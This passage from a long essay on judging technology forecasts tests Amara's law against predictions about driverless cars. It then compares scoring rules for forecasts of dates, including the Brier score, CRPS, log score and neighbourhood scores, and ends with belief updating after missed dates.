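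Even a technology that followed Gartner's hype cycle perfectly would be weak evidence for Amara's law, because the law compares expectations with effects and the chart shows only expectations. The old charts could still be useful, because Gartner's analysts chose the technologies before knowing which would succeed and estimated how many years each would take to reach the plateau. Someone could check every entry on a chart from 2000, including the technologies that have since been forgotten.

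### Ridley's timetable for driverless cars

To use Amara's law as a forecasting rule, we need to know when the short run ends. Ridley puts the changeover at 15 years, which gives the direction of the error but not its size or the date to count from. In his own example, the internet, he counts from 1984, when William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* imagined a world of linked computers, and says that this vision looked overrated 15 years later, when the dotcom bubble burst. By his rule, expectations should have been about right at that point. Counting from the start of the commercial internet, around 1995, would move the 15-year mark to 2010.

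In the same 2017 column, Ridley applied the law to driverless cars. He would "almost guarantee" a rash of reports ten years later (2027) that reality had fallen short, with more jobs for drivers than ever. Ten years after that (2037), he expected autonomous vehicles to start "popping up everywhere", making the pessimism look foolish.

Disappointment with self-driving cars came before 2027, the year Ridley was describing. Rodney Brooks's *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026) recounts how General Motors suspended its driverless taxi service, Cruise, in late 2023, after one of its cars dragged a person who had been hit by a conventionally driven car for tens of feet. By January 2024 sceptics felt vindicated and people were talking of a new "AI winter", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024). If this was the disappointment Ridley had in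 mind, it arrived in 2023, with a signed timing error of −4 years and a pace ratio of 10 ÷ 6, or 1.67. However, because his forecast was for 2027, there is still time for a second round of gloomy reports.

The recovery is also ahead of schedule. *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* (Axios, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, was providing more than 500,000 paid trips a week with 3,500 vehicles. By September it was open to the public in 14 American cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). If 14 cities count as "everywhere", Ridley's second forecast has an error of −11 years and a pace ratio of 20 ÷ 9, or 2.2. Most people would set a stricter threshold, and on that basis the forecast is still open.

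Growth has also been uneven. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, puts Waymo's driverless rides in California at about 357,000 a week in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier but only 8% above the previous peak in April. Nearly half the miles its cars drove there from July to September had no passenger aboard. In the same three months, the Alphabet division that includes Waymo and other ventures lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million, according to Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*.

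Ridley got the order of events right, but they happened sooner than he forecast. This doesn't confirm the long-run half of the law. In 2017, enthusiasts were saying that lorry and Uber drivers would soon all be redundant. A few thousand driverless taxis fall far short of that, so people who believed it overestimated the effect for 2026, as the law predicts for the short run. The long-run half would need driverless vehicles to do more than those enthusiasts imagined, and nobody can check that yet.

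### Brooks's scorecard

Brooks, a roboticist, has tested his own judgement more strictly than Ridley. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions about driverless cars, AI and space travel, and he has promised to review them every New Year's Day until 2050. He also keeps a chart of 20 predictions that major executives had made about driverless cars by 2017. Eighteen of them named dates up to 2025, and by his judgement none had come true by January 2026. Although Brooks is a sceptic who may have collected the boldest predictions, and he scored them himself, this is some of the best evidence for the short-run claim because the predictions were on record before their dates came due.

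Most of his own predictions say that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year. Three of them concern the spread of driverless taxis:

| Service | No earlier than | Situation in late 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 10 major US cities | 2025 | 11 cities by June 2026 | Held |
| In 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | 14 cities in September 2026 | Will probably hold |
| Any pick-up and drop-off point within an area of one major US city | 2032 | Available in San Francisco by the end of 2024, with remote human help | At least 8 years too late, if remote help is allowed |

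The first result is generous to Waymo, since Brooks had specified that the same cars would also have human drivers at other times. The second is closer than he expected. In January 2026 Waymo was in five cities and planned to reach ten during the year, so he thought it would have to grow fivefold in 2027, to 50 cities, to prove him wrong. It had reached 14 by September, so it needs to grow about 3.6-fold. If it repeated its 2.8-fold growth from January to September, it would reach 39.

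The definition of "open to the public" matters here too. In September, Waymo was gradually admitting people who had signed up in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. On 14 October it began letting anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa download the app and hail a car, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026).

On the third prediction, Brooks agrees that Waymo's service in San Francisco "looks and feels like" what he described, eight years early, which gives a pace ratio of 14 ÷ 6, or 2.33. But he doesn't accept that it has arrived, because staff in a control centre help the cars when they get stuck. He has created a separate category for such cases, which he calls "hemming and hawing". This reverses the off-on-timing defence, because Brooks is saying the event seems to have happened but hasn't.

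Brooks has a point, since driverless taxis were partly meant to save the cost of the human. But his 2018 wording did not mention remote help, and most passengers would never notice the condition he now relies on. He wrote that the cars were believed to need help every few miles, but the California figures reported by Hubbard show 161,824 stops for remote assistance in the third quarter of 2026, or about one every 200 miles. If that is the right measure of help, the service is much closer to his original description than he thought, and a neutral judge would probably count the prediction as wrong.

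Wording a forecast as "no earlier than" also makes scoring lopsided, because the forecast fails only if the event comes early and remains correct if the event never happens. Brooks predicted that electric cars would reach 30% of American car sales no earlier than 2027. In January 2025, when the latest quarterly share he had was 8.9%, he called himself "way too optimistic", although the prediction as he wrote it is almost certain to hold. He evidently treats these years as rough arrival dates. On that reading, he concludes that his predictions as a whole were a little too optimistic, though he thinks many readers in 2018 found them very pessimistic.

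Brooks's driverless taxi prediction is an exception in his record. It proved too pessimistic within six years, a period in which, under Ridley's rule, people expect too much. Recent AI forecasts have also been too pessimistic. Someone who simply marked down every claim about driverless cars in 2018 would have forecast better than the executives but could easily have marked the claims down too far, as Brooks did.

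Brooks was most surprised by the growth of SpaceX's Falcon 9, a rocket he had not made any forecasts about. When he made his predictions, it had flown 46 times in eight years. By January 2026 it had flown 582 times, a pace of growth he calls very high for any complex technology. He had instead made predictions about the company's next rocket, which its chief executive was promoting and which had still not reached orbit eight years later.

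## Scoring a forecast of a date

The signed timing error can't compare an enthusiast who named a date far too early with a sceptic who said "never", or with a cautious person who gave probabilities. Statisticians have scoring rules that can score all three, but different rules rank different forecasters first.

All the rules can be compared using one invented example. In 1970 three forecasters predict when half of homes will own a certain device. Ownership reaches half in 2010, and a scorer follows the forecasts until 2070. Early is certain it will happen in 1980, and Never is certain it won't happen. Flat is sure it will happen by 2070 but has no idea when, and so gives every year the same 1% chance, for a total of 20% by 1990 and 50% by 2020. Early has a signed timing error of +30 years and a pace ratio of 0.25, but neither measure can be calculated for Never.

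### One deadline at a time

The simplest way to score a forecast of a date is to convert it into a probability that the event will happen by a given deadline and compute the Brier score, which dates from 1950. The score is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened by the deadline and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a fully confident wrong one scores 1, and a 50% forecast always scores 0.25.

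| Deadline question | Outcome | Early | Never | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 1990? | No | 1 | 0 | 0.04 |
| By 2005? | No | 1 | 0 | 0.12 |
| By 2020? | Yes | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| By 2050? | Yes | 0 | 1 | 0.04 |

Early ranks below Never when the deadline is 1990 and above it when the deadline is 2020, so a critic can make either the enthusiast or the sceptic look foolish by choosing the deadline, without any error in the arithmetic. Flat comes second every time. Averaged over the two questions, Early and Never each score 0.5 and Flat scores 0.145.

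### Every deadline at once

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, removes the choice of deadline by adding up the Brier scores for all of them. James Matheson and Robert Winkler proposed it in 1976. For a date, the formula is

CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − 1{t at or after arrival})² dt

F(t) is the probability the forecaster gives to arrival by time t. The second term is 0 before the arrival and 1 from then on. The integral runs over the scoring period, here 1970 to 2070, and a lower score is better.

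Early's F jumps from 0 to 1 in 1980. It is wrong by 1 in every year from then until 2010, and correct before and after, so the score is 30. Never's F stays at 0, which is correct until 2010 and wrong by 1 for the next 60 years, so the score is 60. Flat's F rises by 0.01 a year, so the calculation has two parts:

1970 to 2010: ∫ (t/100)² dt = 40³ ÷ 30,000 = 2.1

2010 to 2070: ∫ (1 − t/100)² dt = 60³ ÷ 30,000 = 7.2

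Flat's total is 9.3.

The CRPS of a date forecast is in years. Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2024) point out in *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* that the CRPS of a point forecast is its absolute error. Somebody certain of 2040 would therefore also have scored 30. A forecast of "never" scored the same as a certain forecast of 2070.

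Flat wins easily, though it uses almost no information, because the score penalizes confident errors heavily. Somebody who gave a 50% chance to 1980 and 50% to "never" would have scored 22.5, better than either certain forecast. Somebody who knew enough to spread the probability evenly from 2000 to 2020 would have done much better, scoring 1.7.

### When the scoring stops

The choice of 2070 was arbitrary, and it matters a great deal.

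| Scoring stops in | Early | Never | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 10 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 2010 | 30 | 0 | 2.1 |
| 2020 | 30 | 10 | 5.2 |
| 2040 | 30 | 30 | 8.4 |
| 2070 | 30 | 60 | 9.3 |

If scoring stops before 2040, Never is ahead of Early. They tie in 2040, and Early is ahead after that. From 2010 on, each extra year adds one point to Never's penalty and nothing to Early's, so the stopping date determines how much credit a forecaster gets for being right about direction. If scoring stops late enough, any forecaster who predicted the right change will beat any forecaster who denied it, however wrong the predicted date was.

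The scorer has to choose the stopping date, because mathematics doesn't determine it. The scorer can justify the choice, for example by using the years over which people were relying on the forecast, but has to make it before the result is known. A scorer who already knows the arrival year can pick a stopping date that makes a particular forecast win.

### Why the rule should favour honesty

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. Flat believes there is a 20% chance of arrival by 1990. Answering 20% gives an expected Brier score of 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2², or 0.16. Answering 0% gives 0.20 and answering 50% gives 0.25, which are both worse because lower Brier scores are better.

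The Brier score is proper, meaning that forecasters expect their best score from reporting their true beliefs, because it squares the gap between forecast and outcome. If it used the plain gap, Flat, who sees a 20% chance of arrival by 1990, would expect a penalty of 0.32 from answering 20% but only 0.20 from answering 0%. Flat would do best to call arrival by 1990 impossible, and the public would lose a warning about a one-in-five chance. The CRPS is also proper, since it is a sum of Brier scores. Under it, Flat expects a penalty of 16.7 from reporting those beliefs, 25 from claiming to be certain of 2020, and 50 from saying "never".

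The window that Mullins used to score old forecasts, 30% of the horizon on either side of the named date, is not proper. Flat's median is 2020, a horizon of 50 years, with a window from 2005 to 2035 and therefore a 30% chance of success. But a horizon of h years gives a window of 0.6h years, so Flat should push the date back until the window reaches 2070:

1.3 × h = 100, so h = 77 years

Under the rule, Flat's best answer is 2047, which has a window from 2024 to 2070 and a 46% chance of success. This is the best answer even though Flat puts a 77% chance on the event coming before 2047. As it turned out, a forecast of 2020 would have passed and one of 2047 would have failed, but nobody in 1970 could have known that.

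Windows also have sharp cutoffs. A forecaster who named 2000 would fail, because that window closes in 2009, but one who named 2001 would pass. Early and Never both fail, so the rule doesn't show which did better. Where a forecaster gave an explicit range, Mullins used that range as the window, so "some time between 1970 and 2070" would be certain to succeed.

Another proper rule, the interval score, penalizes wide ranges as well as misses. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) uses it to score forecasts of deaths in armed conflict. For a range meant to have a 90% chance of containing the answer, the score is the width plus 20 times the distance by which the range misses. Flat's range would be 1975 to 2065, which scores 90. Early's range has no width and misses by 30 years, so it scores 600. A correct range of 2000 to 2020 would score 20.

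The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, ran annual competitions in which teams gave probabilities for the weeks when the flu season would start and peak. The score was the logarithm of the total probability a team had given to the correct week and the weeks immediately before and after it. This window rule could reward teams for misreporting their beliefs. Bracher (2019), in *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score*, imagines a forecaster who thinks weeks 3, 4 and 5 are equally likely for the peak. Reporting this honestly has an expected score of −0.27, while claiming to be certain of week 4 scores 0, the maximum, whichever of the three weeks is right.

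In another of his examples, a forecaster who gives week 2 a 60% chance does best by claiming to be about 91% sure of week 3, even though it isn't the likeliest week. Bracher also rewrote real forecasts for 2016/17 from Los Alamos National Laboratory, one of the stronger entrants, to exploit the rule as fully as possible. The average score improved from −0.39 to −0.33 for the start of the season and from −0.48 to −0.43 for the peak. He strongly doubted that anyone had cheated on purpose, but noted that teams often tune their models to the contest's score, which could produce the same distortion without their noticing. The rule had a reasonable motive, since a week's error makes little practical difference to a hospital. The competition used this score until its 2018/19 edition, according to *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020).

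### Whether a near miss deserves credit

The ordinary log score has no window. It is the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened, and a higher score is better. Statisticians have no settled convention on this, though recent work mostly makes lower scores better for every rule, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025). Flat gave 2010 a 1% chance and scores ln 0.01, or −4.6. Early and Never gave it no chance, so each scores ln 0, or minus infinity.

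The log score is proper, but it gives no credit for putting probability on years close to the right one. Suppose the event happens in 2010. One forecaster put 99% on 2009 and 1% on 2010, and another put 1% on 2010 and 99% on 2060. Both get a log score of −4.6, the same as Flat. On the CRPS, where lower is better, the first scores about 1 and the second about 49. A forecaster certain of 2009 does as badly on the log score as Early or Never.

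There is a serious argument for ignoring how close a wrong date was to the right one. The statistician José Bernardo wrote in 1979 that a scientist's conclusion should be judged only on the probability given to a small interval around the true value. Suppose an event happened in 2010, and one forecaster had given 60% to 2010 and 40% to "never", while another had been certain of 2012. The CRPS is 9.6 for the first and 2 for the second. Lower scores are better, so the CRPS favours the forecaster who had ruled out 2010.

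Hegre and colleagues show a similar conflict using death counts. In one place nobody dies, and in another 101 people do. For both places, one model gives a 90% chance of no deaths and a 10% chance of 101, and the other gives a 50% chance each to no deaths and 120. The second model has the better average CRPS, 30 against 41.4, because 120 is close to 101. On the log score it is infinitely worse, because it gave 101 no chance.

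Hegre and colleagues used the CRPS as their main measure. Their second was a log score on groups of numbers fixed before the contest, such as 51 to 100 and 101 to 250. The model that said 120 then gets credit for an outcome of 101, since both are in the same group. Grouping can still be proper. Pic and colleagues prove that any proper rule stays proper if the scorer first transforms the forecast and the outcome in the same way. The flu contest broke this condition by pooling the probabilities around whatever outcome occurred.

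For dates, the equivalent is to ask for a probability for each decade. Flat gives the 2010s 10% and scores −2.3. Fixed decade boundaries are still crude, because if the event happens in 2010, a forecaster certain of 2019 gets full marks and one certain of 2009 gets none. Capping the penalty, as the flu contest did at −10, prevents an infinite loss for Early and Never but makes the rule slightly improper.

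### The double penalty in weather forecasting

Weather forecasters have argued for decades about how to score near misses. If a model forecasts a storm ten kilometres from where it strikes, scoring the forecast at every point on the map counts the error twice, as a false alarm where the model put the storm and as a miss where the storm hit. Meteorologists call this the double penalty, and it means a model can score better by forecasting no storm.

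Skok and Pic (2026), in *A dataset of one-dimensional idealized probabilistic fields*, measure the double penalty with an artificial weather map, a line of 101 points with one bump. A forecast with the bump in the right place has a mean squared error of 0.19. With the bump 25 points away, the error is 110, worse than the 65 for a forecast with no bump. On all three scores they compared, the displaced forecast and the one with no bump do equally well when the displacement is about 15 points. One of these scores, the CRPS of the value at each point, doesn't prevent the double penalty because it is still calculated separately at each point.

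The same thing happens with dates if the scorer asks separately whether the event will happen in each year and adds the Brier scores. Early gets 1 for 1980, when nothing happened, and 1 for 2010, when the event happened, for a total of 2. Never gets only the second penalty, for a total of 1, and Flat gets 0.99, which is hardly better. Early would still get 2 if its date were 2009. The CRPS on an arrival date does give credit for nearness, because it scores whether the event has happened *by* each year. Early is then wrong only between the two dates, and a closer forecast is wrong for fewer years.

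The double penalty also affects how people build models. AI weather models trained to minimise squared error learn to produce unrealistically smooth forecasts, according to *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (2025). The effect is greatest for small features. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) calculates that squared error penalises the same 50-kilometre error 1,600 times as much for a thunderstorm system as for a wave that spans much of the planet. Technology forecasters face a similar pressure to be vague if critics punish a specific wrong date more than a general prediction of change.

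Meteorologists' usual remedy is neighbourhood verification, in which they ask whether the event happened nearby. *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations* (2026) uses a square about 33 kilometres wide around each point. A common measure, the Fractions Skill Score, compares the share of each neighbourhood in which the event was forecast with the share in which it occurred:

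score = 1 − (sum of squared differences between the shares) ÷ (sum of squared forecast shares + sum of squared observed shares)

A perfect forecast scores 1. In Skok and Pic's test, with neighbourhoods of ten points, the forecast that was 25 points off scored 0.27 and the forecast with no bump scored 0, so the ranking was reversed.

Some meteorologists use neighbourhoods in time instead of space, so the score can also be applied to Early. The arrival is treated as a single event, and a window of n years slides along the calendar, running past both ends of the century. Windows of 30 years or less never contain both 1980 and 2010, so Early scores 0, the same as Never. For longer windows the score is 1 − 30 ÷ n, which gives 0.4 at 50 years and 0.7 at 100. A rule of thumb in *How to derive skill from the Fractions Skill Score* (2023) sets the threshold for a useful forecast at just over 0.5 for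 an event this rare. Early passes it with a window of about 60 years, twice the timing error, so by this measure the forecast was useful only to people who didn't need a more precise date.

The method requires choosing how wide a neighbourhood to use instead of how much credit to give. It is still unclear whether different neighbourhood scores correct the double penalty equally well, so *Investigating How the Fractions Skill Score and Brier Divergence Skill Score Reflect* (2026) sets out to compare two of them.

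### Rewarding direction in conflict forecasting

Researchers who forecast wars have tried to credit both near misses and correct direction. *Lessons from an escalation prediction competition* (2022) describes a contest in which 15 teams forecast changes in the number of deaths from armed conflict in Africa. One of the contest's measures, which built on the "earth mover's distance", gave credit to models that were slightly wrong about the place or month. The earth mover's distance treats a forecast as a pile of earth and measures how far someone would have to carry it to reach the outcome.

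For a date, that distance is the average gap between the forecast's possible dates and the true one. It is 30 years for Early and 26 for Flat, so Flat gets very little credit for admitting uncertainty. The distance alone is also an improper score, because somebody with Flat's beliefs would expect 33.3 from reporting them and a better score, 25, from claiming to be certain of 2020. The CRPS corrects this by subtracting half the average gap between two dates drawn at random from the forecast. Flat's score is then 26 − 33.3 ÷ 2, or 9.3 again.

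The contest's measure of direction started from the absolute error and added a penalty when a team forecast a clear rise in deaths and they clearly fell, or the reverse. On this measure, a forecast of "no change" everywhere beat all the teams. Bracher, Rüter and colleagues (2023), in *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions*, explain that a team can avoid the penalty completely by never committing to a direction. In forecasts for whole countries, "no change" averaged 0.374, better than the 0.385 of the organisers' own combined model. On squared error it was far worse, 0.800 against 0.559.

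Under this rule, even a forecaster who is fairly sure of the direction does best by reporting a smaller change than they expect. Bracher and colleagues simulate a forecaster who is 62% sure of a clear rise and whose range has its middle at a rise of 0.12 on a logarithmic scale. The best number for that forecaster to report is about 0.06. The independent judges noticed the problem and relied mainly on squared error. Anyone who wants to score technology forecasts with a bonus for getting the direction right should first work out what forecasters would say to collect it.

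### Events that have not happened yet

Many forecasts need scoring before anyone knows how they will turn out. Suppose someone scores the three forecasts in 1995, knowing only that the arrival date is later than that. Statisticians call such a date "censored". Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends with some patients still alive.

With the CRPS, the scorer can add up the scores for deadlines that have already passed, since later events can't change them. The rest of the total depends on the arrival date.

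| Forecaster | Score so far, in 1995 | Best possible score by 2070 | Worst possible score by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 15 | 15 | 90 |
| Never | 0 | 0 | 75 |
| Flat | 0.5 | 8.3 | 33.3 |

The Never forecast has a perfect score in 1995 because the event hasn't happened yet, but it could still end with 75 if the event came the next day. The Early forecast can't finish below 15. A partial score is still proper if the scorer fixed the 1995 check in advance, but it can't distinguish forecasters who agree about the years up to 1995. For example, someone certain of 2000 would also have a perfect score in 1995.

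The log score treats "not by 1995" as a single outcome and takes the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to that outcome. Flat gave it 75% and scores −0.29, Never scores 0, and Early already scores minus infinity. If the event happens later, the scorer uses the probability given to the actual year, so the log score also separates whether an event happens from when.

Two common shortcuts are improper. One is to stop scoring a forecast when the event happens. This leaves out the later years, when "never" is wrong, so a forecast of "never" would get a perfect score whatever happened. The other is to average the errors only for events that have happened. Forecasters would then face no penalty for naming a date for something that never happens, and they would have an incentive to predict many remarkable events.

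### What being early or late costs

The unweighted CRPS treats a year too early and a year too late as equally bad, but the two errors rarely cost the same. Suppose a company pays $1 million a year to stay ready for the device, and would lose $80 million once if it were unready when the device became common.

A company that believes Early gets ready in 1980 and pays $30 million over 30 years. One that believes Never does nothing and loses $80 million in 2010. One that believes Flat should get ready once the chance of arrival in the coming year, given that it hasn't happened yet, reaches 1 in 80. That chance rises from 1 in 100 in 1970 to 1 in 80 in 1990, when 80 possible years remain, so the company pays $20 million over 20 years.

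Early was therefore a better guide than Never if being caught unprepared costs more than 30 years of readiness. If the loss were only $20 million, a company that ignored Early would have been better off, even though Early was right about the device. For a user like this, a forecast that was right but early is worth following if the timing error multiplied by the yearly cost of readiness is less than the loss from being unprepared.

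These costs are a proper score for that one company, because its expected cost is lowest when it acts on its honest beliefs. Other companies have different costs. For a single deadline, suppose every ratio of the cost of preparing to the loss avoided, from 0 to 1, is equally common among users. The Brier score is then twice the average cost that users could have avoided with perfect foresight. The CRPS adds this up over all deadlines, so using it without weights assumes that every deadline and every cost ratio is equally common among users.

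A scorer who cares more about some users can weight the CRPS, but if errors after the arrival simply count double, a forecaster who believes the chance is 20% scores best by saying 33%. A method that avoids this problem uses another formula for the CRPS, given by Pic and colleagues, that averages over probability levels instead of dates. At the 20% level, the scorer takes the year by which the forecaster sees a 20% chance of arrival and adds a penalty of 0.2 for each year it is too early or 0.8 for each year it is too late. Never arriving counts as arriving in 2070, the end of the period.

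| Probability level | Charge per year too early | Charge per year too late | Early | Never | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 | 0.8 | 6 | 48 | 4 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 15 | 30 | 5 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 24 | 12 | 8 |

Averaging over all the levels and doubling the result gives 30, 60 and 9.3 again. Giving the low levels more weight suits people for whom surprise is expensive, and it widens Early's lead over Never. Never beats Early at levels above two-thirds, where waiting is more expensive. The one-off loss of $80 million doesn't match any level exactly, but its effect is similar to that of a low level. With Flat's beliefs it leads to the same year, 1990.

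The other safe method is to weight calendar years. A manufacturer deciding in 1970 whether to build a factory that must pay for itself by 1990 should count only deadlines up to 1990, which gives Early 10, Never 0 and Flat 0.3. Weather services vary their priorities in a similar way. The exact timing of strong wind often matters less for public warnings than whether the wind comes, according to *Regional data-driven weather modeling with a global stretched-grid* (2024).

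Weights can also turn the CRPS into a measure of pace. If the weight on each deadline is 1 divided by the number of years since the forecast, a point forecast's score depends only on its pace ratio. Early scores ln(40 ÷ 10), or 1.39, Never scores ln(100 ÷ 40), or 0.92, and Flat scores 0.22. Early, which was wrong by a factor of four, now scores worse than Never, which denied the event, and doesn't draw level until the deadlines extend to 2130.

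## Separating whether from when

The forecaster who was certain of 1980 made two claims about the household device. One was that half of homes would own it some day, which was right, and the other was that this would happen in 1980, which was wrong by 30 years. The CRPS combines both into a single number of years, so it can't show how much the forecaster gained from the right claim and lost from the wrong one. To find out, we can write the forecast as a product:

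F(t) = p × G(t)

F(t) is still the forecaster's probability that the event happens by year t. The new quantities are p, the probability that the event ever happens, and G(t), the probability that it has happened by year t if it happens at all. G rises from 0 to 1, while F levels off at p. The remaining 1 − p is the probability that the event never happens.

The formula comes from medical statistics, where it is called the mixture cure model. Boag (1949) and Berkson and Gage (1952) introduced it, according to *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (2026). In this model, a treatment cures some patients, who never relapse, and the others eventually relapse. A doctor who sees a healthy patient three years after treatment can't tell which group the patient belongs to. Similarly, someone waiting for an invention can't tell whether it will arrive later or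 never, and has only one case to observe.

### Two parts of one score

The log score depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to the actual arrival year, T. That probability is p × g(T), where g is the density of G, meaning the chance per year. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the score splits in two:

log score = ln p + ln g(T)

The term ln p depends only on the forecast of whether the event happens, and ln g(T) only on the forecast of when. Medical statisticians use the same split. In *A multiple imputation approach to distinguish curative from life-prolonging effects* (2024), the likelihood for patients whose true status is known separates into a part about who relapses and a part about how soon, and different patient characteristics can affect each part.

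Suppose again that three people make forecasts in 1970 and that the device first reaches half of homes in 2010. Early is less extreme than before, giving a 95% chance that the device will ever reach half of homes and a bell curve for the date, centred on 1980 with a standard deviation of ten years. A sceptic gives only a 20% chance that it ever will, and spreads that chance evenly over the century to 2070. A patient believer gives the same 95% chance as Early but spreads it evenly over the same century as the sceptic.

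| Forecaster | p | Timing, if it happens | ln p | ln g(2010) | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.95 | Bell curve around 1980 | −0.05 | −7.72 | −7.77 |
| Sceptic | 0.20 | Any year to 2070 | −1.61 | −4.61 | −6.21 |
| Patient believer | 0.95 | Any year to 2070 | −0.05 | −4.61 | −4.66 |

Higher scores are better, so Early comes last, behind the sceptic, who thought the device would probably never catch on. Early gained 1.6 points over the sceptic by being more confident about the direction, but lost 3.1 because the narrow bell curve gave 2010 about one chance in 2,250, against one in 100 for the flat forecast. The patient believer predicted the direction no better than Early and the timing no better than the sceptic, but still scored higher than both.

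Early lost to the sceptic because the forecast was both early and precise. With a standard deviation of about 13 years instead of ten, Early would have tied the sceptic. Early's bell curve would also have scored best of the three if the device had arrived by 1996, and would have beaten the sceptic if it had arrived by 2004. A forecast that was right but early can therefore deserve more credit than a doubter's if the event happens before a certain date, which depends on how sure the forecaster was.

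The bell curve wrongly puts 16% of its probability before 1970, when Early made the forecast. Moving that probability to later years raises Early's score to −7.60 but changes nothing important.

If the device had still not arrived by 2070, each score would have depended only on p. The sceptic would have scored ln 0.8, or −0.22, and the two believers ln 0.05, or −3.0 each. The bell curve would not have lowered Early's score further, because there would have been no arrival date to compare it with.

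### What a missed date should do to a belief

While people are still waiting, the score doesn't separate as neatly into whether and when. If the device hasn't arrived by 1990, the forecaster is scored on 1 − pG, the probability they gave to that outcome, where p is the probability that it ever arrives and G is the probability that it arrives by 1990 if it ever does. Neither p nor G can be recovered from that number alone, and a missed date counts against both.

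Before the wait, the forecaster's probability falls into three parts: pG for arrival by year t, p(1 − G) for arrival later, and 1 − p for never. When year t passes without the event, the first part disappears. The other two now have to add up to 1, so we divide them by their total, which is 1 − pG. The new chance that the event ever happens is

p′ = p(1 − G) ÷ (1 − pG)

The same rule is easier to use as odds. A 95% chance is odds of 19 to 1, and reaching year t without the event multiplies the odds by 1 − G, the share of the forecaster's timing distribution that falls after t. Early's bell curve has 16% of its probability after 1990, so odds of 19 to 1 become about 3 to 1, or a 75% chance.

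| No arrival by | Early | Patient believer | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| 1980 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.18 |
| 1990 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.17 |
| 2000 | 0.30 | 0.93 | 0.15 |
| 2010 | 0.025 | 0.92 | 0.13 |

By 2004, someone who had held Early's view in 1970 should have been more doubtful than the sceptic, and just before the device arrived they should have given it a 1 in 40 chance. The patient believer had almost nothing to revise, because they had never expected the device by any particular date.

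This matters for the off-on-timing defence. If Early is still saying in 2009 that the device is on its way, and it arrives a year later, Early will feel vindicated, but the belief that came true was the patient believer's. Sticking to the 1970 forecast would have meant giving up around the turn of the century. Early must have replaced it with a looser one at some point, and the question is whether Early told anyone.

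A forecaster who starts out certain that something will eventually happen (p = 1) never has to revise that probability, however long the wait. This is a good reason to distrust anyone who is that certain.

### The hope function

Psychologists have tested whether people revise their beliefs this way, using a search for a letter instead of a forecast about an invention. In *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) asked people to imagine looking for a letter that has an 80% chance of being in a desk with eight drawers, and is equally likely to be in any of them. As they imagined opening the drawers one by one and finding nothing, they had to judge how likely it was that the letter was in the desk, and how likely that it was in the next drawer.

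The long-run answer comes from the update formula, with G equal to the fraction of drawers searched. The chance that the letter is in the desk falls to 7 in 9 after one empty drawer, 2 in 3 after four and 1 in 3 after seven. Meanwhile, the chance that it is in the next drawer rises from 1 in 10 at the start to 1 in 9, 1 in 6 and finally 1 in 3.

One example comes from the geneticist Raphael Falk, whose dean had said he might call between ten and eleven. Falk was putting fruit flies to sleep with ether, one bottle at a time, and they would wake and escape if he had to stop halfway through a bottle. As the hour passed without a call, he thought it less and less likely that the dean would call at all, but he grew more and more nervous about starting another bottle. Both reactions were right, because the chance of any call was falling while the chance of a call during the next bottle was rising.

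The patient believer's forecast behaves like the desk. The chance that the device arrives in the coming year rises from just under 1% in 1970 to 1.5% in 2010 and 16% in 2069, while the chance that it ever arrives falls from 95% to 92% to 16% over the same years. So after decades of failure, an engineer may be right that success is closer than ever, and a critic may also be right that it looks less likely than ever. But the engineer needs a reason to think there is a latest possible arrival date, as the desk has a last drawer. Under Early's bell curve, the yearly chance peaks at about 12% in the early 1990s and falls below 1% by 2010.

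None of the 61 American university and school students in the study gave a correct set of three numbers. Thirty-five saw that long-run hope should fall and 27 that short-run hope should rise, but only 12 saw both. Two mistakes explain most of the answers. Some students kept the long-run chance at 80% however many drawers were empty. One wrote that "finding empty drawers doesn't change probability that letter is in desk". Others kept the chance for each drawer at 10% and took ten points off the long-run chance for every empty drawer. That leaves 10% after seven empty drawers, but the right answer is 33%.

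The student who stays at 80% resembles a technology enthusiast who is as sure as ever after the predicted date has passed. The student who subtracts ten points each time becomes too pessimistic, and the error is largest near the end. Nobody in the experiment was judging a technology, but the same mistake could partly explain why cynics underestimate a technology after a disappointing decade, which is one way to read the long-run half of Amara's law.

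Falk and colleagues found a version that some people could solve, with ten drawers, two of them locked, and a letter equally likely to be in any of the ten. The locked drawers represent the chance that the letter is somewhere else, so students only have to count the remaining drawers. A third of a new group of 54 got this right, and in a later group of 109 students in Jerusalem, 44% solved the long-run question and 67% the short-run one. Both groups then got a problem with the same structure about a late-night bus that might have stopped running, with minutes in place of drawers, and nobody solved it. Waiting for a technology is much more like waiting for the bus than searching a desk, so forecasters probably don't do this arithmetic by instinct.

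### When nobody knows the speed

Early's belief collapses because a bell curve puts very little probability far from its centre. Few people who name a date have good grounds for such a narrow spread. Someone who is unsure how fast things move should react differently to a missed date.

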